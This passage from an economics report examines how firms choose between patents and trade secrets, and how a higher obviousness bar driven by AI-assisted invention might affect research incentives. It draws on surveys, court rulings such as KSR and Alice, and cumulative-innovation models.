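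Other estimates vary widely. A European survey from the same period found that large firms patented about 36% of their product innovations, but nearly 80% in pharmaceuticals. A study of 2,800 winners of an award for significant new products found patents on only 10% of them.

These surveys mostly covered manufacturers or large firms. *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) used a US Census Bureau survey of more than 40,000 businesses a year from 2008 to 2015, weighted to represent all but the smallest firms. About 5% of firms rated utility patents, the ordinary kind of patent on an invention, as somewhat or very important, while 14% gave trade secrets that rating. Only 1.4% of firms obtained patents, but those firms did 87% of the research and development. A change in patent law could therefore affect most private research even if it affected very few businesses.

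Mezzanotti and Simcoe also found that firms that valued patents tended to value trade secrets too. They take this as a sign that firms can't easily replace one with the other. It could also mean that firms with more inventions have more use for every kind of protection. Firms were asked how important each method was to the whole company, so the survey can't show what a firm would do with a particular invention if it lost the patent.

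More recent official figures show the same preference. The table gives the share of US companies with research spending that called each method very important in 2022, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*.

| Industry | Trade secrets | Utility patents |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 45.5% | 28.1% |
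| Pharmaceuticals and medicines | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 57.9% | 44.7% |
| Machinery | 43.4% | 37.9% |
| Software publishing | 45.0% | 16.2% |
| Finance and insurance | 80.4% | 5.9% |

Drug companies rate trade secrets slightly above patents, but this doesn't mean they could do without patents. Secrecy can protect their manufacturing methods and unpublished data, but not molecules that a competitor can analyse. Software publishers look much less exposed to a higher patentability bar, since only about one in six considers patents very important.

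Those ratings come only from companies that do or fund research. Across all US companies, 7.3% used trade secrets and 1.6% used utility patents in 2021, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry*. In manufacturing, the figures were 20.7% and 8.3%.

### What happened when copying became easier

The best historical parallel to AI-assisted reverse engineering comes from nineteenth-century chemistry. The economist Petra Moser studied inventions shown at world's fairs, which displayed both patented and unpatented work. De Rassenfosse reports that only about one exhibit in nine at London's Crystal Palace in 1851 had a patent. Chemical firms relied heavily on secrecy because rivals struggled to find out what a dye or a medicine contained.

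Chemical analysis then improved, helped by the publication of the periodic table in 1869. In *Innovation without Patents* (2012), Moser found that chemical inventors became more likely to patent relative to inventors in other industries. In the earlier formula, better analysis raised *h*, the risk to a secret, and firms responded by moving to patents.

AI could have the same effect on modern firms by helping competitors work out a material's composition or how a manufacturer made it. But the nineteenth-century firms could switch to patents that were as strong as before. If AI also makes the material obvious, patenting will be a worse option for a modern firm too.

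### When governments changed the rules

During the Second World War, the US patent office placed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications and lifted them all together when the war ended. Gross (2019), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that affected firms moved their patenting into other fields, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they made it harder to commercialise the inventions and build on them.

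This is good evidence that secrecy can impede later research, but it probably overstates how much voluntary secrecy does so. A firm that chooses secrecy can sell its product and tell selected partners how it works, while the orders restricted both. The government also picked technologies with military uses, which may have developed differently after the war anyway. About 6,500 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to the National Science Board.

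Changes to publication rules are a milder test of how firms choose between patents and secrecy, because they alter how much a firm reveals by applying. The 1999 US law sped up licensing, but it also meant that many firms could no longer keep an invention secret after the patent office refused a patent. Boot and Vladimirov (2025), in *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy*, examined a reform that made information about patent applications widely accessible. Some firms then patented more, while others patented less and relied more on secrecy, depending on how attractive their innovation prospects were.

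Boot and Vladimirov explain the split by how rivals use the information. Firms that can see each other's improvements to existing technology find it easier to cooperate, and after the reform they charged higher markups. A larger share of patents covered improvements that didn't disrupt existing technology. Some firms with disruptive projects used secrecy to stay committed to them. The extra disclosure therefore had drawbacks for the public, since customers paid higher prices and patents covered more routine work.

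States and courts have also strengthened trade-secret law at different times, which lets economists compare firms before and after. *Trade Secrets and Innovation* looked at the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, under which a court can keep an employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably lead her to use her old employer's secrets. It linked the doctrine to worse innovation, as measured by patents. Some of this came from firms replacing patents with secrets, which doesn't necessarily mean they invented less. But the results were also consistent with inventors having less reason to impress other employers once it became harder to move.

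The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 made it easier to sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court. *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets* (2026) compared listed US firms before and after the law and found that declarations of trade secrets rose more in industries where secrets were already important. This suggests that firms respond to stronger protection, but it doesn't show that they keep inventions secret instead of patenting them. A firm may describe its existing secrets more carefully when it has a better chance of enforcing them.

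Stronger laws against theft can't do much about the risk that AI adds, which comes mainly from independent discovery and reverse engineering. In the third row of the opening table, the firm has a 30% yearly risk of losing its secret. If theft accounts for 5 percentage points of that risk and a new law stops all theft, the secret's value rises from $25 million to about $29 million, still less than the patent's $35 million.

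### Are firms hiding AI-assisted inventions?

There don't seem to be any published figures from 2025 or 2026 on whether firms are moving AI-assisted inventions from patents into secrecy. Official surveys show no move towards secrecy between 2018 and 2022. The share of companies with research spending that called trade secrets very important fell from 51.7% to 45.5%, while the share for utility patents fell from 31.3% to 28.1% (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics). These surveys don't settle the question, because most of the AI tools that firms now use for research came out after 2022.

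The closest recent study, *Measuring AI innovation with trademark data* (2026), found 215 Italian firms with AI trademarks and only 35 with AI patents. Many of the trademark firms may have secret methods, but others may be selling a product built on someone else's model. The two groups also differ in what they do, with digital services making up 35% of the trademark group and 17% of the patent group. Even a comparison of similar firms wouldn't show whether any of them had stopped patenting.

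A useful survey would record what share of their AI-assisted inventions firms patent, publish or keep secret, and why, and would be repeated with the same firms a few years later. The reasons matter because a firm that expects a refusal for obviousness is reacting to the patentability bar, while one that worries about competitors mining its applications with AI might choose secrecy even if patents were easy to get. Keller (2026), in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, describes patent filings as the world's largest open-source intelligence database.

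Firms may also change what they keep secret. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of generating scientific ideas to approach zero while physical testing stays expensive. If they are right, rivals will find it easier to rediscover a secret idea than to reproduce secret test results. For example, two battery companies might get the same 10,000 candidate materials from a public model, but if one had already tested 3,000 of them, it would know which of those to avoid. Its rival would have to steal the results or pay to run the same tests.

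## What a higher bar does when inventions build on one another

For a single invention, a higher patentability bar can only reduce what the inventor expects to earn. But in many industries each invention builds on earlier ones, which economists call cumulative innovation. A patent holder's main worry there is that the next invention may take its customers while its patent is still in force. A higher bar makes a firm less likely to get a patent, but it also makes rivals less likely to get the patent that would displace it. The second effect can be larger, and then a higher bar encourages research.

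### Fewer patents that last longer

*A Patentability Requirement for Sequential Innovation* (O'Donoghue, 1998) considers firms that repeatedly overtake one another. If each firm profits only until a rival improves on its invention, it may not earn enough to pay for its research. Refusing patents on small advances makes firms aim for larger ones. These take longer to achieve, so each leading firm stays ahead for longer and firms have more reason to invest.

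Hunt's *Patentability, Industry Structure, and Innovation* (2004) reaches a similar result in a model where firms can't choose the size of their advances and learn it only when they succeed. If an advance is large enough for a patent, its inventor can combine it with all earlier advances and sell the best product on the market until someone makes the next patentable advance. If it is too small, everyone can use it for free, including the current patent holder, whose product therefore stays ahead by the same margin.

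Hunt's example of such free advances is the work on engine cowlings and wing shapes by NACA, the US agency that later became NASA. In the 1920s and 1930s, NACA gave its results to everyone, and aircraft makers around the world quickly adopted them.

A simplified version of Hunt's model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the firms in an industry together make λ advances a year on average. Each advance is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 1, and a patented advance of size *u* earns its owner *u* × $100 million a year until a rival displaces it. Only advances larger than *s* qualify for a patent.

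A new advance has a 1 − *s* chance of qualifying, and those that qualify have an average size of (1 + *s*)/2. Multiplying the two gives an expected profit of (1 − *s*²)/2 × $100 million a year. Rivals make patentable advances at a rate of λ(1 − *s*), and this risk adds to the discount rate *r*, just as the risk of losing a secret does. In units of $100 million, a new advance whose size nobody knows yet is worth

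$$V = \frac{(1-s^2)/2}{r+\lambda(1-s)}$$

Raising the bar reduces both the expected profit on top and the risk of displacement underneath. The value is highest where

$$\frac{\lambda(1-s)^2}{2} = rs$$

Hunt's condition for the best bar reduces to this one if all sizes are equally likely and setting up a laboratory costs nothing. The table uses a discount rate of 10%.

| Bar (*s*) | Advances that qualify | Value with 0.4 advances a year | Value with 1.2 advances a year |
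|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $100 million | $38 million |
| 0.5 | 50% | $125 million | $54 million |
| 0.67 | 33% | $119 million | $56 million |
| 0.9 | 10% | $68 million | $43 million |

In the slower industry, the best bar is 0.5. Half of all advances then earn nothing, but a patent holder stays in front for five years on average, compared with two and a half with no bar. A bar of 0.9 would raise that average to 25 years, but so few advances would qualify that research would pay less than with no bar.

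In the faster industry the best bar is 0.67. A bar of 0.9 is still better than none, but it costs inventors more than a fifth of what they could earn, and at 0.95 the value drops to $30 million.

In Hunt's account, fast-moving industries should have the higher bar, even though patents there last the shortest time, because a higher bar adds profit at the end of a patent holder's lead. If rivals would otherwise displace the holder within a year, that profit comes soon and is worth nearly its full amount. If they would take 20 years, the firm discounts it so heavily that it hardly affects today's decision.

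### What this implies for AI

Hunt suggests that if research became more productive across the whole economy, the bar might have to rise to get the full benefit. AI could make research more productive in this way. Suppose it triples the rate of advances from 0.4 to 1.2 a year while firms do the same amount of research. With no bar, the industry's return on that research rises only from $40 million to $46 million a year, because firms displace each other three times as often. If the bar starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.67, the return rises from $50 million to $67 million.

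But leaving the bar at 0.5 would still give a return of $64 million, while raising it to 0.95 would give only $37 million, less than before AI. An official who isn't sure how much AI has sped up invention therefore loses little by moving the bar slowly, and could do much more damage by raising it too far.

The law might make part of this adjustment without any official deciding on it. Hunt points out that if research costs and productivity influence what courts consider obvious, the legal test works much like the one in the model. Courts would bring those factors into the test if they assumed that the skilled person has ordinary AI tools. But nothing in the legal test would stop the bar at the height that encourages the most research.

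Patent law also applies the same standard to every industry, although the best standard differs between them. A standard that suits software could be too strict for an industry that improves its products once a decade. Hunt sees an element of industrial policy in this, because a stricter common standard draws firms into fast-moving industries and away from slow ones.

In this model, the bar changes how many firms do research but not how hard each one works. *Nonobviousness and the Incentive to Innovate* (Hunt, 1999) fixed the number of firms instead, so the bar changed each firm's effort, but the results for a whole industry were the same. Even the best bar leaves less research than society would want, because an inventor profits from an advance only until someone displaces it, while the public benefits from it forever.

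### When the argument fails

The result depends above all on the assumption that unpatentable advances don't displace the patent holder. If they did so as often as patentable ones, a higher bar wouldn't give the patent holder any more time before being displaced. In the slower industry, raising the bar from 0 to 0.5 would then cut the value of a new advance from $100 million to $75 million instead of increasing it to $125 million.

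Unpatentable advances are probably a mix of two kinds. Some, like a free coating that makes every pump last longer, leave the patented pump better than its rivals. Others, like a free design that does the same job as the patented pump, eliminate its lead. In the slower industry, a bar of 0.5 is better than none only if fewer than about 38% of unpatentable advances are of the second kind. AI could easily push the share above that, because a rival can ask a model for hundreds of ways to do what the patented product does.

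Another problem is that the bar in these models is based on an advance's size, while the legal test is whether a skilled person would have found the advance obvious. The painkiller that failed the legal test in 1965 was a large but predictable improvement. Suppose AI makes half of all advances obvious regardless of size. In the slower industry, the value of a new advance falls from $100 million to $83 million, even though patent holders keep their lead for as long as they would with a bar of 0.5. If AI instead made only the larger half obvious, the value would fall to $42 million.

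Anyone who uses Hunt's result to argue that AI won't harm research needs evidence that the inventions AI makes obvious are mostly small. This is plausible, since a minor variation should be easier for a model to generate than a new kind of product. But in drug research, a small change to a molecule can make a large difference to patients.

The model also assumes that small advances reach the public even though nobody can patent them. Pollock (2006) quotes the argument that an inventor with a small improvement may hold it back until a second improvement makes the two patentable together. A higher bar then delays useful products. A small advance that needs expensive development may never reach the market.

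A different kind of bar would require inventors to develop an invention further before they can patent it. Klein (2024), in *Patent policy, invention and innovation in the theory of Schumpeterian growth*, models this because 40–60% of patented inventions never become commercial products. In the model, firms patent and sell the inventions that are cheapest to develop. They patent the next cheapest without developing them, hoping for licence fees, and drop the most expensive.

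A stricter development requirement makes patents more expensive, so firms do less research. But a firm that has already paid for most of the development has less left to spend before it can sell. Using figures chosen to match the US economy, Klein finds that fewer inventions appear but more of them reach the market, and that growth and welfare increase. This kind of bar would stop a firm from patenting a long list of untested AI suggestions without denying a patent to a drug merely because an AI model could have predicted it.

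### Paying the pioneer

In Hunt's model every firm has the same chance of displacing others and of being overtaken later. The incentives are harder to get right when one firm makes a breakthrough and others improve on it. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (1991), Suzanne Scotchmer argued that patent law should reward early inventors fully for the foundation they provide while leaving later inventors enough profit to fund their improvements. In 1995 Jerry Green and Scotchmer modelled how patents should divide the profit between early and later inventors.

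Suppose a pioneer could spend $45 million to invent a new kind of battery that would earn it $30 million. A second firm could then spend $60 million adapting the battery for aircraft and earn another $100 million. Together the firms would spend $105 million and earn $130 million, so society should want both projects. But if the second firm owes the pioneer nothing, the pioneer would lose $15 million, so it never starts and neither battery is developed.

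A patent that covers both uses can solve this if the firms agree on a licence before the second one invests. The aircraft battery makes $40 million after costs. If the firms split that evenly, the pioneer ends up $5 million ahead and the second firm $20 million ahead.

Whether the second firm develops the aircraft battery can depend on when it negotiates the licence. If it spends its $60 million first, the two firms bargain over the whole $100 million that the product will earn. An even split gives the second firm $50 million, which is $10 million less than it spent. If it expects this loss, it won't develop the battery.

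The effect of a higher bar on the pioneer depends on which invention fails to clear it. If the original battery is too obvious to patent, the second firm doesn't need a licence, and the pioneer again loses $15 million. If only the aircraft battery is too obvious, the pioneer may gain, because it can license several firms, none of which would have a patent to keep the others out. If this lets it take $35 million of the $40 million instead of $20 million, it can afford research costing $65 million instead of $50 million.

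AI seems more likely to make the improvements obvious, because anyone who has read the pioneer's patent can ask a model how to build on it. That would favour pioneers but leave less profit for the firms that develop the improvements. If those firms can keep only $5 million of an expected $40 million, a small cost overrun would wipe out their profit.

Koo and Wright (2002) object that most models of this problem give time only a minor role. If the pioneer's patent has two years left, the second firm may wait for it to expire rather than pay the pioneer a fee. The pioneer then loses that fee, and the public gets the aircraft battery two years late.

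### When imitation speeds up invention

Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, go further and argue that some industries may innovate more without patents. One example is software, where Lotus 1-2-3 built on the earlier spreadsheet VisiCalc, and Microsoft's Excel then built on Lotus. An imitator in such an industry is also a potential inventor and may have ideas that the original firm lacks.

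Their model has two firms and a series of inventions, each possible only after the one before. If one firm works on the next invention, it succeeds with probability *p*₁. If both work on it, the chance that at least one succeeds is *p*₂, which is higher because they try different approaches. Without patents, each firm can copy the other's inventions and earns a share of the profit.

Suppose every invention is worth $10 million. One firm has a 60% chance of making the next one, and two firms have an 84% chance between them. If there is only one invention to make, a firm working alone expects to earn $6 million, but a firm with a competitor that takes half the profit expects to earn $4.2 million.

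With a long series, each success also creates the chance of another. Ignoring research costs, a firm alone expects

$$\$10\text{ million} \times \frac{0.6}{1-0.6} = \$15\text{ million}$$

Two firms together expect $10 million × 0.84/0.16 = $52.5 million, or about $26 million each. The competitor takes half of the profit but keeps the series going for so much longer that the first firm is better off. With an even split, this is true whenever

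$$p_2 > \frac{2p_1}{1+p_1}$$

which is the condition in Bessen and Maskin's paper. In the example, two firms need a better than 75% chance of success between them.

Bessen and Maskin think this may explain why Apple ran full-page advertisements in 1981 welcoming IBM's first personal computer. But an advertisement is weak evidence of what a firm expects to earn, and Apple may just have wanted to look confident.

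Bessen and Maskin argue that a patent holder may fail to license its competitor, even when the two could share the extra profit, because the patent holder doesn't know how much the competitor's research will cost. Suppose the next success is worth $50 million, counting all the later inventions it makes possible. Having the competitor also do research raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points, which is worth $12 million. There is a 90% chance that the competitor's research costs nothing and a 10% chance that it costs $3 million, but only the competitor knows which.

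To attract the competitor in both cases, the patent holder would have to cut its fee by $3 million. In return it would get a 10% chance of another $12 million, worth $1.2 million on average, so it keeps the fee high. One time in ten, the competitor then turns down the licence, and society loses research that would have cost $3 million and produced $12 million. If expensive research were the usual case, the patent holder would charge less, and Bessen and Maskin find that patents would then do better than no patents.

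In their review *Intellectual Property*, Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) make a cautious case for patents that are broad but short, partly because broad patents protect early inventors whose work others build on. They add, in a passage Bessen and Maskin quote, that the benefits disappear if licensing fails.

Several conditions have to hold before abolishing patents would help in this model:

- Rivals must need time or specialised skills to imitate, because if anyone could copy immediately, the inventor would earn nothing.
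- The firms must try different approaches.
- A patent must be broad enough to block the next invention.
- Very valuable inventions can't be too rare compared with ordinary ones.

For the firms themselves to prefer a world without patents, competition must also not destroy much of the profit. In the example, each firm must keep at least 29% of an invention's value to do better than it would alone.

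AI could undermine the first two of these conditions. If it lets rivals copy a program in a day, competition may leave each firm with much less than 29%. And if both firms ask the same model the same question, the second firm adds little to their combined chance of success. If that chance fell from 84% to 65%, each firm would expect to make about $9 million, less than the $15 million it would make alone.

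Some evidence suggests that AI makes researchers more alike. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. The narrowing is small, and the study looked at scientists choosing what to study rather than firms trying to solve the same problem. It is still a reason to doubt that ten firms using the same model would produce ten different approaches.

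Bessen and Maskin compare patents with no patents, rather than a high bar with a low one. A higher bar moves an industry only part of the way towards having no patents, because the remaining patents can still block later research. Their model therefore supports raising the bar mainly where doing so would remove the patents that competitors most need to license.

### A treasure hunt in the laboratory

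Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025), in *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, ran an experiment on how people search when the first discoverer does or doesn't get exclusive rights to the discoveries that follow. Groups of four players searched a map of hexagons, 5% of which contained treasure, in clusters of three. The first treasure found in a cluster was worth 320 points. The other two were worth 80 each but were much easier to find. In each round, every player learned the cost of a search, between 5 and 35 points, and chose whether to search or skip. Players could see everyone's successful searches but only their own failed ones.

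With protection, whoever found the first treasure in a cluster had the sole right to search next to it; without protection, anyone could. Fifteen groups played each version and another 34 people played alone, for a total of 154 people. Each person played four games of 50 rounds.

| | With protection | Without protection |
|---|---|---|
| How often players searched for a first treasure | 60% | 53% |
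| How often they searched for later treasures | 78% | 90% |
| Searches per treasure found | about 7 | 8.4 |

Protection clearly reduced searching for later treasures, and the effect was larger when searches were expensive. The increase in searching for first treasures was not statistically significant. Lampert and colleagues' explanation is that people tend to give rare events too little weight, so a bigger but unlikely prize hardly changes what they do. In support, the researchers found that people playing alone searched about as often when the first treasure was worth 260 points as when it was worth 320.

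Protection may still have had an effect on first discoveries that was hard to detect with only 15 groups in each version of the experiment. The theory predicted that players would search for a first treasure at costs of up to about 21 points with protection and 17.6 without. The median player's actual limits were 22 and 19, a difference of 3 points compared with the predicted 3.4.

Without protection, players also needed 20% more searches to find each treasure, because several people dug around the same discovery. Firms using similar AI tools could duplicate one another's work in the same way, particularly if they keep their failed experiments secret.

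Even in the unprotected version, the player who found a first treasure always kept its 320 points, whereas a firm without a patent may also lose profit on the original invention to copiers. The experiment is therefore evidence about exclusive rights over improvements, which was Scotchmer's concern, and much less about whether firms need patents to recover the cost of the original invention. Players also couldn't sell each other licences, so protection kept everyone else out completely.

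Lampert and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which protection reduced both the number and the quality of innovations, and two that found little or no effect. Firms with finance departments may also weigh rare prizes more carefully than people playing a game, though investors in a project with a 5% chance of success can easily lose patience too.

### One owner with many unrelated inventions

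All these models describe inventors who build on each other's work in the same field. The owner of an AI system might instead produce a pump seal, a battery material and a crop treatment in the same month. None of these replaces the others, and a rival may take years to improve on any of them.

Suppose that, in the simplified version of Hunt's model, nobody ever displaces the patent holder. A higher bar then can't lengthen the holder's lead. Raising the bar from 0 to 0.5 cuts the value of a new advance by a quarter, because the smaller advances no longer earn anything. The single-invention answer still holds for inventions like these.

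Hunt also assumes that a patent holder does no research towards the next advance. This is partly reasonable, because a firm gains less than its rivals do from replacing a product it already sells. But if the firm's AI system can look for the next improvement at almost no cost, even that smaller gain may justify the search. The firm may then replace its own product several times before a rival does, and it needs less help from a higher bar to keep its lead.

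Having one owner may also solve the pioneer's problem. In the battery example, a firm that could develop both batteries itself would make $25 million without negotiating a licence. But the owner might lack the factories or expertise for aircraft batteries and still need a partner. Bessen and Maskin's argument about licence fees would then be stronger, because a firm with patents in 50 unrelated fields probably knows very little about its partners' costs in any of them.

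The cumulative models are therefore most useful for fields where many firms improve the same product, such as software or computer chips. They are much less useful for a company that uses one system to search for inventions in many fields. An AI developer could be in both situations, because rivals may overtake its latest AI model while its older patents in other fields remain valuable.

### Near and distant ideas

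AI may also change what kind of invention firms attempt. Bazzichi and colleagues model research as combining existing ideas, which can be closely related or far apart. Distant ideas are harder to combine, but success brings a larger advance and more profit. In their model, AI performs some research tasks and makes every combination easier, distant ones most of all.

This alone would lead firms to attempt more distant combinations. But AI helps their rivals too, and each success earns a monopoly only until the next one. A distant combination also opens up new opportunities for others. When physicists and economists created econophysics, for example, researchers in both fields could follow with ideas of their own. A firm that makes a distant combination therefore attracts the competitors who will displace it. In the model, more automation would never make firms choose closer ideas if distant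 ones did not attract these competitors.

In the main simulation, firms choose more distant ideas as AI does more of the research tasks, until its share reaches about 80%. They then move back towards closer ideas, but knowledge keeps growing faster because successes become more frequent. In another simulation, distant ideas bring larger advances and open up more opportunities, and new competitors interfere less with one another. Firms start moving back towards closer ideas when AI does only about 25% of the tasks, and knowledge growth begins to slow at about 70%.

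These percentages come from parameters chosen to illustrate the model, so they aren't forecasts for any industry. The model also treats the price of AI as given, although a few companies supply most of it and could charge more or keep the best systems for themselves.

Better AI may not speed up invention at every stage either. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, assume that AI condenses existing knowledge and that people then use the condensed knowledge to produce new ideas. Condensing saves effort but can discard knowledge that would have proved useful. In their model, faster AI progress makes research less productive over a middle range, even though it raises long-run growth.

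Bazzichi and colleagues find that firms usually choose ideas that are closer together than would be best for society. This holds whenever each success adds less than about 172% to existing knowledge, which would cover almost any real invention. Firms count the profit they'll lose when others build on their work, but not what the public gains from it.

They suggest that stronger and longer protection might encourage bolder research. Every success in their model earns a monopoly, so the model can't show what a higher bar for patents would do. By O'Donoghue's reasoning, refusing patents on combinations of close ideas could also help, because it would give firms a reason to attempt bigger advances and more time to profit when they succeed.

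But an obviousness test that takes account of AI might block patents on distant combinations as well as close ones. If courts come to treat distant connections, like the one between a fan and an owl's wing, as obvious, firms will lose patents on the combinations that this model suggests they already attempt too rarely.

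## What firms did when patent protection weakened

Economic models can't settle whether a higher patentability bar would reduce research, because their results depend on their assumptions. Hunt's model supports a fairly high bar in fast-moving industries. In a newer model by Ting Pan and Di Wang, whose abstract appears in Charles River Associates' *IP Literature Watch* (2026), growth falls whenever the bar rises. A stricter standard in that model raises the average quality of patented inventions only a little but sharply reduces their number.

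Courts have weakened patents several times, and economists have studied what firms did next. A firm that loses protection may spend less on its own research. Other firms may also do more or less research that builds on its invention. Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, treats these as separate effects, and most studies measure only one.

### The ruling that raised the obviousness bar

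The closest precedent is *KSR v. Teleflex*, the 2007 car-pedal case, because it changed the obviousness test itself. According to *The Federal Circuit's New Obviousness Jurisprudence*, Rebecca Eisenberg expected at the time that the Federal Circuit would change what it said about obviousness but not how it decided cases. Harold Wegner expected the outcomes to change too.

Wegner seems to have been right. Holte and Sichelman (2019), in *Cycles of Obviousness*, compared court decisions from before and after the ruling and found that judges held patents obvious substantially more often afterward, although the Federal Circuit changed less than the district courts. The true change may be larger, because an owner who knows that a patent has become weak can settle or decide not to sue, and then no judge rules on it.

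There doesn't seem to be a published study of how *KSR* affected research budgets. Such a study would be hard to do because the ruling applied to every field at once, leaving no unaffected firms for comparison, and the financial crisis disrupted budgets a year later. A researcher could still compare fields where examiners began refusing many more applications for obviousness with fields where they didn't. For now, the best evidence comes from rulings that took patents away on other grounds.

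### Software after *Alice*

In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court decided that running an abstract idea on a computer doesn't make it eligible for a patent. Eligibility is a separate test from obviousness, but the ruling weakened protection for inventions that AI could also make harder to patent, such as software that merely automates a familiar business practice. The ruling came as a surprise, as the Federal Circuit's ten judges had split five to five on part of the case. Firms couldn't adjust in advance, which makes the ruling's effects easier for researchers to measure.

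Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*, first estimated which existing patents the ruling had weakened. They trained a language model to tell about 33,700 applications that examiners had refused because of *Alice* apart from successful applications in related fields. They then used the model to score 642,678 older patents, and it classified 111,420 of them, or 17%, as likely to fail in court.

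A firm counts as heavily exposed if its doubtful patents were valuable relative to its sales. The researchers compared how more and less exposed firms changed between 2011–2013 and 2015–2017. Their sample has 3,402 listed companies, of which 1,020 had affected patents and the rest were competitors.

Patenting fell at exposed firms of every size, and the researchers estimate that the ruling reduced the number of patents by at least 3,237 a year. On other measures, small and large firms fared very differently. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. Small firms are those with fewer assets than the median firm selling similar products.

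| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Patents relative to sales | −68% | −51% |
| R&D relative to sales | +93% | No significant change |
| Operating margin | −30.9 percentage points | No significant change |
| Market value relative to book value | −13% | No significant change |

These figures weight each patent by its estimated value to shareholders. With patents weighted by citations instead, small firms' R&D rose by 56% and their margins fell by 18.6 points. The direction of these effects is therefore more reliable than their size.

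Acikalin and colleagues think small firms did more research when each invention had less protection because they were trying to rebuild the advantages they had lost. Rivals' products became more like theirs, and venture capital funding for start-ups in their markets roughly doubled relative to their sales. Firms facing more competition may have to invent faster to keep their customers.

There are two reasons for caution about the R&D result. First, the researchers divided R&D by the previous year's sales, so the ratio would also rise if sales fell. But sales would have to fall by almost half to produce a 93% rise on their own, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Second, the language model was right about 80% of the time, in a test where always guessing "not refused" would have been right 67% of the time. Errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is, though.

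A more serious problem is that every firm in the sample was publicly traded, so even the small ones were much bigger than a typical start-up. The data also end in 2017. A firm can raise its research spending for three years while its profits fall, but probably not for ten.

Large firms may even have gained from the ruling. Their sales growth rose by 1.2 percentage points, and other companies sued them for patent infringement less often. The paper's abstract reports that their market values also rose, but the paper's estimate of that rise isn't statistically significant.

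Large firms also spent about a fifth less, relative to sales, on buying companies that owned patents, presumably because they could now copy some technology for free. This hurts small firms that hope to earn their return by being acquired, and small firms were already at a disadvantage in such deals. A working paper by Li Guo and Yang Yu, also in the Charles River Associates newsletter, found that in US patent sales from 1975 to 2012, the larger a firm was relative to the other party, the larger its share of the gains.

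The effects of an earlier ruling also suggest that weaker patents can encourage research. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to let an infringer keep selling its product and pay damages. In *Roadblock to Innovation*, Mezzanotti compared firms that had faced different amounts of patent litigation before the ruling. Those that had faced more went on to produce more and better patents, and the publicly traded ones increased their R&D. But *eBay* mainly made lawsuits less threatening. Firms could still get patents and collect damages, so the findings are weak evidence of what happens when firms can't get a patent at all.

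### Investors after the rulings on genes and diagnostics

Two other Supreme Court rulings weakened patent protection in medicine. *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012) made it hard to patent a diagnostic test that relies on a natural relationship, such as the link between the level of a chemical in a patient's blood and the right dose of a drug. *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013) ended patents on human genes that a company had merely isolated.

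Taylor (2022), in *Patent Eligibility and Investment*, surveyed 474 venture capital and private equity investors about these two rulings and two others, *Alice* and *Bilski*, on software and business methods. The table shows how the investors said they would respond if patents became harder to get.

| Industry | Would invest less | No impact |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 82% | 14% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 81% | 14% |
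| Biotechnology | 79% | 17% |
| Semiconductors | 67% | 30% |
| Computer hardware | 61% | 33% |
| Software and the internet | 39% | 53% |
| Construction | 24% | 71% |

The changes investors said they had already made were much less dramatic. Only 38% knew any of the four rulings, and a third of those said the rulings had affected their firm's decisions about whether to invest. Of that third, 49% had cut investment overall, 34% had moved money between industries and 8% had invested more. So about one in six investors who knew any of the rulings, or about one in sixteen of all respondents, had cut overall investment because of them.

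Among investors who knew about the rulings, pharmaceuticals made up 26% of the industries they had moved money out of, compared with 11% among those who didn't. For software, the figures were 21% and 7%. The comparison is rough because the two groups probably differ in other ways, since investors who follow patent law are more likely to back companies that depend on patents.

The main weakness of Taylor's survey is that its respondents may not represent investors as a whole. Only about 3% of the investors he contacted took part, and his 2017 database would have missed anyone who had left the business because of the rulings. He also notes that the early questions, about how much patents matter, may have influenced the later answers. Even so, respondents rated the quality of the people at 7.8 out of 9 and the availability of US patents at only 5.3.

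The software answers are also hard to reconcile with the *Alice* study. Two in five investors said weaker patents would make them invest less in software, but start-ups in the markets most exposed to *Alice* raised more venture money. Individual investors can easily misjudge the overall effect, because one who loses interest in a company with weakened patents may not think of the new competitors that other investors will now fund.

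Sarnoff and Noonan (2022), in *More on Professor Sarnoff's Perspective on Tillis Patent Eligibility Bill*, disagree about whether the rulings harmed diagnostics. Sarnoff cites a submission from the Association for Molecular Pathology to argue that investment in diagnostics hasn't fallen. But that doesn't prove the rulings were harmless, because gene sequencing became much cheaper in those years and investment might otherwise have grown.

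### Drugs that lost a patent during development

Drug research offers more precise evidence because researchers can match each project to its patents and see how far it got. Gaessler and Wagner (2019), in *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*, followed 920 drug candidates in 2,788 projects, each testing a drug against a particular disease. For every project, someone had challenged a patent on the drug at the European Patent Office, which ruled before the project ended.

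A company that lost its patent could still get Europe's ten years of regulatory exclusivity, so it usually lost only some of its protected years. If a drug takes eight years to develop, its patent has 12 years left at approval, and a European extension can raise this to the maximum of 15. Without the patent, the company gets ten years, so it loses five. If development takes 13 years, the patent and extension together last 12 years after approval, so the company loses two.

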